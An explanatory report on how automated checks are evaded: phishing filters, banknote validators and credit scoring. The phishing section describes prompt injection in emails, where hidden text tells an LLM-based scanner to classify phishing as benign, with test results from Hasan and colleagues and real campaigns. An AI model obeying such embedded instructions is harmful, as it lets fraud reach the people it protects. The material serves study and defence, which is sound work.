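Spammers still use the older tricks. In *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (2026), Kochavi and Wolstencroft describe a campaign that Microsoft noticed by accident. Microsoft had written a rule to find emails that hid instructions for AI systems in characters that a computer reads but a screen doesn't display. On 9 February 2026 the rule began to match far more mail than usual, but most of these messages contained no instructions. As ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* explains, the senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding",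 so the recipient saw the whole word while a filter could read "fun" and "ding".

Spammers can insert invisible characters into a message, much as they inserted stray punctuation in 2004. The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026) reports that messages matching Microsoft's rule for this trick rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, then fell sharply in mid-May. These figures count only messages the rule recognised, so they don't show how many reached an inbox. Microsoft advises stripping out invisible characters before any filter processes the text, and treating their presence as suspicious, since ordinary mail rarely contains them.

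In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to visible tampering. Before classifying a message, their system corrects spelling and separates words that a phisher has run together. It correctly classified 94.3% of a later set of emails that the developers had kept out of training. Labeling every email legitimate would have been correct for 83.3% of them. The legitimate emails dated from 2001 and 2002 and the phishing emails from 2015 to 2024, so the system may have gained some of its accuracy by telling old mail from new.

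Some good-word attacks now hide the added text from the reader. IT Brew reports phishing emails that contained an Adidas newsletter or, in one case, an entire romance novel, in type too small to see. The security specialist who described them to IT Brew had counted a few dozen distinct cases in a week but had not seen the trick work. Sublime Security, a company that sells email protection, says attackers copy newsletters that have already passed spam filters. Hidden text can outweigh the visible words when a filter adds up word scores, but it can't change who sent the message or where its links lead. Sublime caught one such message because it had suspicious links, an urgent tone and a sender who had never written to the recipient before.

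### Instructions addressed to the filter

A large language model can act as a filter if someone asks it whether an email is phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models that newer ones have since replaced. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%.

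Those scores are too low for an inbox that receives mostly legitimate mail. In a separate test with 170 safe emails in English, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10.0%, Claude 2.4% and Grok-3 24.1%. When Hasan and colleagues translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the models' average rates rose to 13.7%, 24.1% and 43.3% respectively. Speed is another obstacle. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the detector that used GPT-4 took 5.7 seconds per message, compared with 0.04 seconds for PiMRef.

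Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in professional business language. The models had caught nearly all of the originals, but GPT-4o missed 4.2% of the rewritten emails and Claude missed 12.7%. Grok-3 missed none, but this is less impressive because it also flagged many safe emails.

Language models, unlike word-counting filters, are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the email as text, so an attacker can put a sentence in the email that looks like an instruction. Hasan and colleagues inserted six kinds of false instruction into the 189 rewritten emails, such as a note from a supposed supervisor ordering the model to call the message safe. GPT-4o missed 1.1% of the resulting 1,134 messages, Claude 2.9% and Grok-3 1.6%. GPT-4o and Claude missed a smaller share than they had without the false instructions. A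 crude instruction can give the attacker away, because an honest sender has no reason to tell a filter what to decide.

In another test, Hasan and colleagues added one instruction to each of 1,000 otherwise unchanged phishing emails, and Grok-3 missed 12.3% of them. They count this as the attack's success rate, but Grok-3 misclassified 12% of the balanced set without any instruction, so the attack may have had little effect.

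Attackers use prompt injection on real targets. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a false Booking.com invoice from September 2025, with hidden text that told an "LLM" to classify the message as benign. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that, by June 2026, almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime, had seen in real email was meant to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. Neither account gives a success rate. Some attackers have targets beyond the filter. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

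### What the large providers disclose

The filters that protect most people belong to a few companies, and outsiders can't test them properly. Google gives a 99.9% figure for Gmail without the data behind it. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paubox, but that count doesn't show how many got through.

A researcher can send trial messages to a personal Gmail account and see whether they reach the inbox. That shows how Gmail treats those messages from that sender, but not what share of all spam it misses, because only Google sees the mail it blocks. Lowd and Meek could use real Hotmail data partly because Meek worked for Microsoft. Most of the recent studies use public collections of email and filters that anyone can download. The poor results of SpamAssassin and Rspamd therefore don't apply to Gmail or Outlook, whose operators can compare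 each message with billions of others and track a sender's behavior over time.

### The reader still has to believe it

A spammer earns nothing from a delivered message until someone replies. Suppose a blunt message reaches 1% of a million inboxes and one reader in 1,000 replies, which makes 10 replies. The spammer then softens the wording until half the messages arrive, but only one reader in 100,000 replies, which makes 5. In this invented example, the filter's detection rate falls from 99% to 50%, but the spammer's income also halves.

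Hidden text lets the spammer escape this trade-off, because the recipient never sees the changes. A filter can restore the trade-off by using only the text the recipient can see. PiMRef converts each email to an image and extracts the text from that image, which removes invisible characters. Any harmless words the spammer adds to fool the filter must then be visible to the person the message is meant to persuade.

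Recent tests suggest that evading detection can make a phishing message less effective. Some phishing emails got past PiMRef because they named no clear sender, but Liu and colleagues point out that readers trust such messages less. In the rewording test by Chen and colleagues, two detectors were examined closely, and requests to log in were 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the messages these detectors missed than in those they caught. A thief who wants a password has to ask for it at some point, though the request can come in a second message or on a web page.

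Language models weaken this constraint because they can reword a message many times with little effort and keep it convincing. It is hard to say by how much, because Chen and colleagues found that most studies assess whether a message looks plausible, and few measure whether anyone clicks, gives away a password or pays. The user studies they reviewed also disagree: one found that people were more inclined to click on model-written phishing, while another found human-written emails more effective.

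## How are machines that check banknotes fooled?

A deposit machine decides on its own whether to credit an account, so a forged note doesn't have to fool a person. The forger can ignore every part of the note that the machine doesn't measure, including parts that a cashier would notice at once. Spam is different in this respect, because a message that gets past the filter still has to persuade a reader.

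In *Banknote identification through unique fluorescent properties*, Ferrero and Montrucchio divide the devices that retailers use to check banknotes into two groups. Ultraviolet lamps, infrared viewers and magnifiers help a person judge a note, while automatic devices classify it as genuine or counterfeit without human judgment. The automatic device inside a cash machine is called a validator.

### From paper to a decision

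A validator pulls the note past a set of sensors. *Joint Banknote Recognition and Counterfeit Detection Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Han and Kim, 2019) describes the usual sequence, in which the software first crops the image and identifies the note's denomination and orientation. It then checks for signs of forgery. Where it needs to look depends on the results of the first step, so a mistake there can spoil the second.

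Checking a banknote in visible light is seldom enough, because a good colour printer can reproduce what the eye sees. Some inks that look alike to a person look different in infrared. When infrared light shines through a genuine euro note, a strip appears down the centre, but the counterfeit that Han and Kim show beside it has no strip. Genuine dollar notes show a dashed strip in reflected infrared. Many machines also have magnetic sensors and ultraviolet lamps, which make certain inks glow.

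The software then compares each measurement with a stored range. Chambers, Yan and colleagues, in *Currency Security and Forensics*, a survey of the field, describe these as learned thresholds that serve as templates of known good values. If a note misses a threshold, the machine treats it as either counterfeit or worn out. In symbols, a simple validator accepts a note when

*l*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ for every property *i* that it checks

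where *x*ᵢ is the measurement and *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the limits. The watermark, the feel of the paper and anything else outside the list can take any value at all.

Han and Kim replaced the hand-written checks with a small neural network that takes three images of a note (visible, reflected infrared and transmitted infrared) and identifies its denomination, its orientation and whether it is genuine in one step. Engineers don't have to design a new check for each new type of counterfeit, but the network still needs examples of that type. Its training data held 18,321 genuine euro notes and 3,476 images of counterfeits, three-quarters of which Han and Kim had made by flipping the 869 originals. They divided one collection into training and test sets, so the test gives little evidence of how well the network would detect a forgery of a design that the collection lacks. They make a similar criticism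 of an earlier study that reported 100% detection, because all its counterfeits came from general-purpose scanners.

Machines that check banknotes have to work quickly, which limits the detail they can use. Han and Kim used images of 60 by 120 pixels so that a small computer could process them in real time. A €50 note is 140 mm long, so each pixel covers more than a millimetre of it. An image that coarse can show whether a strip is present, but not whether the fine lines of the engraving are sharp.

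### Room for worn notes

Genuine notes fade, tear and pick up dirt, so machines have to accept worn ones. Chambers and colleagues point out that ink rubs off some areas sooner than others, and that notes deteriorate faster in warm climates. Magnetic ink loses strength with handling, so machines that rely on it make more errors on low denominations, which change hands most often.

Accepting worn notes makes forgery easier. Suppose a new note produces a magnetic signal of 100 units, while the signals of worn genuine notes follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. To accept 99% of worn notes, the bank must set its machine's lower limit at about 57, because 80 − 2.33 × 10 = 56.7. A forger's ink then needs to produce little more than half the signal of a new genuine note. Raising the limit to 75 would stop much of the weaker ink, but also reject 31% of worn genuine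 notes.

More checks make the forger's job harder, but each limit must then be looser if the machine is to accept as many worn genuine notes as before. If a machine makes six independent checks and a worn note has a 99% chance of passing each, it passes all six only 94.1% of the time. To restore the overall rate to 99%, each check must pass 99.83% of worn notes, which lowers the magnetic limit from 57 to about 51. In practice the effect is smaller, because a badly worn note tends to fail several checks together.

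Central banks accept that validators will flag many genuine notes as doubtful. The Bank of Russia's *Унифицированная программа и методика тестирования устройств определения подлинности банкнот (валидаторов)* (2025), its programme for testing validators, begins with a preliminary run on fit notes taken from circulation. A validator can proceed to the main test if it flags fewer than 10% of them as doubtful after a second pass. This is an upper limit for admission, not a typical error rate, but it is a hundred times the 0.1% assumed in the earlier example of a million notes.

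Forgers can exploit the allowance for wear. Chambers and colleagues report that forgers have deliberately dirtied parts of their notes, which makes a missing detail look like wear.

### Six properties and no watermark

The Russian test programme also lists the properties that a validator may check.

| Property | What a sensor looks for |
|---|---|
| Visible image | The printed design in ordinary light |
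| Infrared image | Which parts of the design appear in infrared |
| Magnetism | Magnetic ink in the right places |
| Glowing ink | Parts of the design that shine under ultraviolet light |
| Paper background | Paper that does not glow too strongly under ultraviolet light |
| Green luminescence | Ink that gives off green light when infrared light strikes it |

To pass, a validator must reliably check at least four of the six features, which do not include the watermark. Chambers and colleagues explain that machines have difficulty detecting watermarks and microprinting, and that most security features still depend on inspection by a person.

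The Bank of Russia tells the public to check at least three features of a 5,000-ruble note, and groups the features by how a person would find them: by holding the note against the light, touching it, magnifying it or tilting it. A machine that measures magnetism and infrared absorption checks almost entirely different features, so a forgery can pass either check and fail the other.

A false note made entirely of real parts can pass every physical check. Chambers and colleagues describe forgers who cut genuine notes into strips and rejoin them to make more notes than they started with. The Russian programme tests for a version of this, made by joining halves of two notes with different serial numbers. It applies the test only to validators that can read serial numbers, which must detect that the left and right numbers differ. Like the loan record whose ratio did not fit its income, such a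 note is false only because its parts do not match.

### Moscow, October 2013

On 10 and 11 October 2013, four large Russian banks (Sberbank, VTB 24, Bank of Moscow and Alfa Bank) announced that their cash machines in Moscow and the surrounding region would stop accepting 5,000-ruble notes, then Russia's highest denomination and worth about $155. The Moscow Times' *ATMs Won't Accept Deposit of 5,000-Ruble Notes* attributes the decision to a large number of counterfeits that escaped electronic detection. Alfa Bank refused only notes of the 1997 issue, which were apparently the easiest to forge.

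The forgeries were poor by human standards. According to ATM Marketplace's *Russia busts counterfeiters who exploited ATM auto-deposit* (2013), which cites the news agency RIA Novosti, a gang of seven printed them on plain paper, without watermarks but with the other marks that a cash machine checks. TASS's *Major banks stop taking 5,000 ruble notes in ATMs* (2013) reports that the central bank described notes that only the machines accepted as genuine, such as black-and-white papers with signs of authenticity.

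The gang deposited these notes and then withdrew genuine money, taking out 8.5 million rubles (about $263,000) in two weeks. At 5,000 rubles a note, the machines must have accepted at least 1,700 forgeries, or about 120 a day. When police arrested the seven at an airport in St Petersburg, they were carrying another 15 million rubles in forged notes, enough for 3,000 more deposits. Accounts of the sums differ, and RFE/RL reported an Interior Ministry figure of up to 11 million rubles exchanged through machines in the Moscow and Leningrad regions.

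The threat was hard to see in national statistics. Alexander Yurov, a central bank official, said that banks had found 20% fewer forgeries in the first nine months of 2013 than a year earlier (TASS, 2013). He also described a new trend of forgeries made specifically for cash machines and payment terminals. The 1,700 notes would have been only about 5% of the 35,565 forged 5,000-ruble notes found that year, a total given in UrBC's *Nearly 4,000 fake bills detected in Ural Federal District in 2013* (2014).

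Refusing the whole denomination was an extreme change of threshold. It stopped the forgeries but also rejected every genuine 5,000-ruble note, which a spokesperson for one bank acknowledged was inconvenient for customers repaying large loans. Bank branches still took the notes, but the machines could not accept them again until they had new detection software, which Alfa Bank expected to take until mid-November. The head of the central bank, Elvira Nabiullina, gave a shorter estimate. In TASS's *Banks would require up to two weeks to settle issue* (2013), she says that some banks had evidently failed to equip all their machines in time and would need between several days and two weeks. Even that is slow compared with changing a spam filter, which a mail provider can do on its own servers without waiting for work on machines around a city.

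The press reports don't list the properties that those machines measured, so it is unclear how plain paper passed. Ordinary office paper usually contains brighteners that glow under ultraviolet light, so either the gang had chosen paper without them or the machines weren't checking the background for this glow.

### The same denomination again

In September 2018, Asia-Plus' *Banks in Russia face mass ejection of counterfeit banknotes through ATMs* (2018) relayed a report from the newspaper Vedomosti. The manufacturer NCR had warned banks that people were feeding large numbers of forged 5,000-ruble notes into cash machines with older validators. The losses were unknown, though the report mentions an estimate of several million rubles. Updating the software would take time, so many banks followed NCR's advice and temporarily stopped accepting the denomination, the same remedy as in the Moscow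 case five years earlier.

A fake note may need only one convincing feature to fool a machine. The Association of Russian Banks' *Преступления в банковской сфере*, a digest of press reports on bank crime from early 2020, describes customers who deposited sums of up to 150,000 rubles at Sberbank machines in Krasnoyarsk. The money left their accounts almost immediately in Kurgan, more than 1,500 km away. When staff opened the machines, they found souvenir notes with a metallised security strip glued on. According to the digest, the strip deceived the machines.

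The validators accepted these notes. The bank found the fraud because its security systems flagged an unusual pattern of deposits and withdrawals in the accounts, a check that did not depend on the notes themselves. Police caught the people who made the deposits but did not identify the organisers. The Bank of Russia's equipment rules (2025) now define a "banknote imitator" broadly enough to include both souvenirs that resemble money and printed imitations with machine-readable features.

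Counterfeiters can also sell forgeries that fool machines. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, says it broke up a group that sold counterfeit dollars at half their face value, and that checking devices did not detect the notes. At that price, a buyer needs half the notes to be accepted to break even, which suggests that buyers trusted them. The SBU did not say in its statement which devices the notes had fooled.

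Russian banks found far fewer counterfeits in 2025 than in 2013. The totals below come from UrBC for 2013, the Association of Russian Banks' digest for 2019 and the Bank of Russia's *One counterfeit per one million banknotes* (2026) for 2025. The 2013 and 2019 totals include a small number of coins.

| Year | Counterfeits found | Share that were 5,000-ruble notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 71,433 | 50% |
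| 2019 | 41,355 | 69% |
| 2025 | 6,565 | 62% |

The Bank of Russia's *Detection of counterfeit money* (2020) reports seven counterfeits per million notes in 2019. By 2025 the rate had fallen to one per million. Better validators may have contributed, but we can't tell how much because the counts don't separate counterfeits made for machines from those made for shops. Forgers' preference for the 5,000-ruble note fits an attack on machines. A large note earns the forger more per deposit, and although a cashier is likely to look harder at it than at a small one, a validator applies its checks to both.

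All of these attacks targeted a fixed set of checks. It's unclear from the reports whether engineers set the limits by hand or a learning algorithm set them from examples. This may have made little difference, since a learning algorithm can't use a property that no sensor measures.

### Measuring the fineness of print

Machines can make forgery harder by checking a feature that is difficult to reproduce without a banknote press. In intaglio printing, the printer cuts the design into a metal plate, fills the grooves with ink and presses the paper into them with great force. This produces very fine, sharp lines. Office printers can copy the overall picture but tend to blur those lines.

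A wavelet transform turns this difference into numbers. It separates an image into a coarse version and the detail that the coarse version leaves out. The simplest kind takes neighbouring pixels in pairs and records their average and half their difference. The example below uses invented values for a row of eight pixels from a genuine note and the same row from a blurred copy, where 0 is black and 255 is white.

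| | Pixels | Averages | Half-differences | Variance of half-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 200, 40, 40, 200, 200, 40, 40, 200 | all 120 | +80, −80, +80, −80 | 6,400 |
| Copy | 150, 90, 90, 150, 150, 90, 90, 150 | all 120 | +30, −30, +30, −30 | 900 |

The two rows have identical averages, so they look the same grey from a distance. Their half-differences reveal which one is the copy, and a classifier with a variance threshold of 3,000 would separate them.

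A wavelet *packet* transform repeats the operation on its own results, splitting both the averages and the differences again. This produces a tree whose nodes each measure detail of a particular fineness. The engineer then picks the nodes where genuine and forged prints differ most.

The simple version fails if the note sits one pixel further to the left, because the pairs become 40 and 40, 200 and 200, and so on. Every half-difference is then zero, and the genuine note looks perfectly smooth. The survey *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019) lists a 2009 method by Glock, Gillich and colleagues that addresses this problem with a partly shift-invariant transform, whose output depends less on where the note lies. Several of the same researchers later adapted the idea for phones. *Banknote authentication with mobile devices* (Lohweg, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2013) combines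 features designed to work under varying light with a multi-stage linear classifier, which adds up weighted features much as a simple spam filter adds up words.

Most machine learning researchers meet this work through a public dataset called Banknote Authentication. It has 1,372 specimens, each described by four numbers. Three summarise the wavelet-transformed image: the variance (how widely the values spread), the skewness (whether they lean to one side) and the kurtosis (how much of the spread comes from extreme values). For values *c* with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, these are

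variance = average of (*c* − *μ*)²

skewness = average of ((*c* − *μ*)/*σ*)³

kurtosis = average of ((*c* − *μ*)/*σ*)⁴

The fourth number is the entropy of the image, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of pixels at each shade of grey. It is low for an image with few shades and high for one that uses many shades about equally.

The dataset is small, tidy and easy to use, so researchers also use it in experiments on classifiers trained to resist manipulation, which a later section covers. But it contains no infrared, ultraviolet or magnetic measurements, and its four numbers discard the position of every detail. Shuffling the pairs of pixels in the example above would ruin the picture but leave all four numbers unchanged. In *Detecting Fake Banknotes*, Kalyani, Keerthi and colleagues compare learning algorithms for recognising counterfeits, and they hope such systems will eventually be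 used in cash machines and at shop checkouts. That would take more than a high score on four numbers per note.

An attack on the dataset can also produce specimens that could not exist. Raw kurtosis is always at least one plus the square of the skewness, so an image with a skewness of 2 must have a kurtosis of at least 5. A program that adjusts each number separately may break this rule. Violations are hard to check for because the published values have been rescaled, and some of the "variances" are negative. An attack on these numbers therefore shows how close a specimen lies to the classifier's boundary, but it doesn't produce an image that a forger could print.

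### Altering the picture of a forgery

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Knaup, Holst and Lohweg (2024) altered pictures of counterfeit notes that a wavelet-based classifier could recognise as counterfeit. They increased the variance of the wavelet values in individual detail nodes of the wavelet tree, which produced images that the classifier accepted as genuine.

In the small example, this means raising the copy's half-differences from ±30 to ±55. The variance rises from 900 to 3,025, just over the threshold, and the averages stay at 120. The picture gains fine contrast where the classifier measures it, but its broad design does not change.

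Knaup and colleagues report that 77% of the pixels stayed unchanged in a lower-quality counterfeit and 86% in a high-quality one. The better forgery needed changes to fewer pixels, presumably because it was already closer to genuine print. A person could not see the difference between the altered images and the originals.

This is good evidence that a classifier can depend too heavily on a few statistics of the print, but it is a weaker guide to forgery. The attack requires knowing which features matter, and a forger facing an unfamiliar machine may not know that. Keeping the change small also helps a forger less than it might seem to. Researchers who study adversarial images value changes that people can't see, but the Moscow machines accepted black-and-white paper, and no one was there to notice.

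Knaup, Holst and Lohweg (2025) followed up their earlier work with *Fake Money, Real Threat*, which focuses on producing the alterations automatically. They attack wavelet-based authentication with AdvGAN, a method that trains one neural network to generate changes that fool another. Once trained, the network can alter a new image without a new search. This would help someone who could submit image files to a classifier, but a forger at a deposit machine has to submit paper.

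### Back onto paper

Knaup and colleagues discuss limits on where their 2024 approach applies. The obvious difficulty for a forger is that the classifier receives a sensor's scan of a printed note, not the altered file itself. Ink spreads into the paper, the printer builds greys out of dots, and the sensor adds blur as the note moves past. These effects do the most damage to fine detail, which is what the attack changes.

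Suppose, in the same example, that printing and scanning together preserve 40% of the fine contrast in a file. The forger's original file had half-differences of ±75, which the sensor measured as ±30. To measure ±55, the file would need about ±138. But pixels in a pair that averages 120 can differ from that average by at most 120, because a pixel's value can't go below 0, which is black. The forger can therefore reach at most ±48 at the sensor, which gives a variance of 2,304, and the machine still rejects the note.

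| | Half-difference in the file | At the sensor | Variance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery, unaltered | ±75 | ±30 | 900 | reject |
| Scanned image altered after the sensor | – | ±55 | 3,025 | accept |
| Forgery printed with maximum contrast | ±120 | ±48 | 2,304 | reject |

If a better printer preserved half the contrast, the last row would reach ±60, with a variance of 3,600, and the note would pass. The security of the check therefore depends on which printers forgers can buy as well as on the classifier. A bank could also lose its safety margin by lowering the threshold to 2,000 so that worn genuine notes pass.

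To test the physical attack convincingly, researchers would print altered and unaltered versions of the same forgery on the same printer, feed both through a validator many times in every orientation, and compare how often each passed. The validator would have to examine the print closely enough for the alteration to affect the result. The altered print would also have to pass the infrared, magnetic and ultraviolet checks, and sharpening the visible picture does not help with those.

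Someone could skip the printing by replacing the image after the sensor has recorded it, but that requires access to the inside of the machine. The image is easier to reach on a phone, but the phone normally belongs to the person receiving the note. The forger therefore has no control over the picture, and a recipient who altered it would only be deceiving themselves.

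## How do borrowers and fraudsters manipulate credit decisions in practice?

A loan applicant can change a credit decision by typing a different number, whereas a banknote forger has to produce a physical note. Applicants can also change the information a lender looks up about them, though this takes more effort. Much of the best evidence comes from US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, when many lenders didn't check what applicants told them.

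### False statements on the application

Many of those lenders offered stated-income loans, for which applicants declared their income and assets without proof. Blackburn and Vermilyea (2010), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Misstated Incomes on Mortgage Loan Applications*, compared the incomes on mortgage applications with those that recent home buyers reported in a government housing survey, where they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The gap stayed fairly steady from 1995 but widened around 2005 and 2006. They estimate that the average application in those two years overstated income by almost 20%, more than the 15% that was enough to turn a refusal into an approval in the earlier loan example.

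Lenders' own staff sometimes helped manipulate credit decisions. Blackburn and Vermilyea quote a memo that circulated inside JPMorgan Chase, advising staff on how to get stated-income loans through the bank's automated software. If the software did not approve an application, staff should resubmit it with a slightly higher income: "Inch it up $500". This is a very simple black-box attack. The applicant in the earlier example earned 40,000 and had to claim about 46,100, so adding 500 each time would have produced an approval on the thirteenth resubmission.

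Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found statistical evidence that some mortgage borrowers misreported their assets. Significantly more borrowers reported assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Those who reported above-threshold assets were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, in a sample where 20% of borrowers did so. When the lender had not verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

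Suppose 500 borrowers would report assets just below $100,000 and 500 just above if everyone were honest. A lender that instead sees 250 below and 750 above can infer that about 250 of the 750 raised their figure, but it can't tell which ones. If it suspects all 750, it is wrong about two-thirds of them. Garmaise similarly found that adding such cues to a risk model helped it identify future delinquencies but also made it misclassify some safe loans.

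Blackburn and Vermilyea found only limited evidence that overstated incomes contributed to later defaults. Metropolitan areas with more overstatement had higher delinquency rates in 2008 and 2009, but the link disappeared once they accounted for other factors. Averages for whole areas can't show whether the borrowers who lied were the ones who defaulted, so Garmaise's comparison of individual borrowers is stronger evidence on that point. *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion* found high default rates in the zip codes where incomes on applications had grown faster than incomes reported to the tax authority, but those zip codes were poor to begin with and later lost income, which would have caused defaults anyway.

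Borrowers also lied about how they would use the property. Elul, Payne and Tilson studied investors who said they would live in the homes they were buying. Their loans performed substantially worse than those of similar owner-occupants and declared investors, and made up nearly one-sixth of the loans in default by the end of 2008.

An applicant's choice not to supply proof of income can indicate higher risk. According to *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market*, most of the extra risk in loans with little documentation came from borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to. These borrowers were also more likely to exaggerate their income.

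### Renting a stranger's credit history

People have found ways to add good history to a credit bureau's record and to remove bad history from it, although the first section treated the record as something an applicant can't change.

A US cardholder can name another person as an *authorised user*, who may spend on the card but does not owe the debt. The account's full history then appears on that person's credit file, including the years before they joined (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010, *Credit Where None is Due?*). From 2007, companies sold places on strangers' accounts. The buyer paid a fee and got no card. The account holder generally received a share of the fee, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*.

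Avery and colleagues estimated the benefit by adding an imaginary account to 232,467 real credit files. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit and no late payments, so the results show what a buyer could gain from an especially good one. On their scale, a score of 60 means that 60% of people score no higher. The average score rose by 6.9 points, but for people with at most two accounts of their own it rose from 44.6 to 64.0. A rented account helps people with little credit history more than people with a bad one. Among high-risk ("subprime") borrowers, 46.8% of those with at most two accounts moved up one risk category, compared with 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies.

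Fair Isaac, the company behind the leading US credit score, FICO, tried to remove the benefit altogether. Inman (2007) reported that the next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. This created a legal problem because a federal rule requires lenders to consider the history of accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse. The rule was introduced because women had been unable to get credit when joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. Credit files generally don't show which authorised users are spouses, so a score that ignores all authorised-user accounts also ignores those shared by spouses. Several banks told Fair Isaac that they had relied on FICO to comply with the rule.

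In July 2008, Fair Isaac (2008) announced that it would restore the accounts, using a new technique to reduce the effect of tampering while letting genuine users benefit. The announcement did not describe the technique. Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a guide from a technology vendor, says that many scoring models now give these accounts less weight, especially when the two people share neither a surname nor an address. Such a rule would also penalise genuine users, such as a daughter who had changed her surname on marriage and moved away.

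Fair Isaac did not have to keep the accounts for the sake of accuracy. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or short credit histories, who also have the most to gain from renting an account.

### Disputing debts that are real

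Americans can dispute errors in their credit files. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study cited by NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, found a verified error in the files of one in five consumers. *Credit washing* means disputing real debts to get them removed, often by falsely claiming that an identity thief ran them up.

The deadline for resolving disputes helps people who make false claims. Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands* explains that if a bureau can't respond to a dispute within 30 to 45 days, it must delete the item even if it is accurate. LendingTree notes that the debt often disappears from the file during the investigation, which raises the score. A dispute that eventually fails may therefore still help an applicant who gets a loan before the debt returns.

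A borrower can make a false claim in the time it takes to complete a form, or pay a credit repair company to do it. In 2022, the FTC took action against a company that had filed fake identity-theft reports and later became Turbo Solutions. National Mortgage News reports that a judge ordered the defendants to pay $10 million in penalties and $9.358 million in redress to consumers.

TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, says that lenders soon wrote off 31% of the accounts that people opened after removing debts in this way, against 6% in a comparison group. Credit washing also damages the data that lenders use to build their next models. Once a real default is removed, the file looks like that of someone who always paid. If that person defaults again, a model trained on the file will tend to underestimate how well a clean record predicts repayment.

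It is hard to say how many disputes are false. In an opinion article in American Banker, an industry adviser estimates that over 95% are false at some banks, but this estimate comes from the lenders' side. FrankonFraud's *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026) covers 17.1 million complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, 3.8 million of them with published text, and searches for letters built from shared templates. Repeated wording can expose a company that files disputes in bulk, but a person disputing a genuine error may also copy a letter from a website.

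Credit bureaus that become stricter about disputes can end up rejecting honest ones. ProPublica reports that TransUnion's rate of resolving complaints in the consumer's favour began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and was down by about half by October. ProPublica links the drop to the weakening of the regulator. The bureaus' trade association says that credit repair companies are encouraging complaints about accurate data (Clark, 2025, *Credit Washing Efforts Driving Credit Reporting Complaints*).

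### Invented borrowers and forged papers

Some fraudsters invent a borrower. They may combine real and made-up details into a *synthetic identity*, which starts with no credit history. A good history normally takes years to build, but Microblink describes how fraudsters can give an invented person one quickly by renting authorised-user status on established accounts.

A lender can catch simpler lies by comparing the application with the credit file, but here the two agree because the same fraudster created both. When the payments stop, no real person reports that someone misused their name, so the lender may record the loss as an ordinary default and never discover the fraud.

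If a lender asks for payslips or bank statements to verify income, an applicant who has overstated it has to forge documents that match. Generative AI makes this easier, but the Cotality figures given earlier don't show how many documents people forged with AI or how many of those forgeries worked. A lender can avoid relying on these documents by getting income figures directly from the applicant's bank or employer.

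### What a phone lender rewards

Some lenders in developing countries score people by how they use their mobile phones, which helps them lend to customers without a credit file. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, report that manipulation has become commonplace as borrowers learn which behaviour raises their credit limits. They cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania where qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts.

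Saving to get a larger loan isn't necessarily gaming, because an applicant who leaves the savings in the account has more money to repay with. But an applicant who borrows from a cousin, deposits the money for a week and gives it back has raised their balance without becoming a safer borrower. A lender that looks only at the balance on the day of the application can't tell these two applicants apart.

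Some behaviours are easier to manipulate than others. In a field experiment described later, Björkegren and colleagues found that people could change their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones, which depend on somebody else. Texts were easier to change than calls, and the average length of calls was easier to change than the variation in their length.

### How long a lender waits to find out

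A lender can often expose these manipulations before it pays out, if it makes the right check.

| What the applicant changes | Cost to the applicant | A check before lending |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income or assets | Almost nothing | Tax, bank or employer records |
| Credit history, by renting an account | A fee | Whether the account holder and the user are connected |
| Record of debts, by false disputes | A form or a fee | Whether the file recently lost a debt |
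| Identity | Time, or fees for rented accounts | Official identity records |
| Phone use | Calls, texts or money tied up in savings | Behaviour over a longer period |

Without such a check, the lender may learn nothing until payments stop. Avery and colleagues, who designed their model to resemble those in the industry, classed borrowers as bad if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during an 18-month period. An email provider can discover a spammer's trick within minutes, but a lender using this definition must wait a year and a half for full results.

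Suppose a new trick gets 30 bad borrowers a month past a lender's model. Even if they all miss the first payment, due after one month, the first group takes about four months to fall 90 days behind. By then the lender has approved 120 of them, which will cost €960,000 at €8,000 per bad loan, the figure used earlier. If the borrowers make payments for a year before they stop, the wait grows to 16 months and the number of bad loans to 480, though the lender loses less on each one.

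Early results can also be falsely reassuring. Blackburn and Vermilyea note that delinquency rates on US subprime mortgages fell until about 2005, and suggest the decline may have given lenders confidence. House prices were rising quickly, and many borrowers expected to replace an unaffordable mortgage with a cheaper one. Lenders could not see the full risk of overstated incomes until prices fell.

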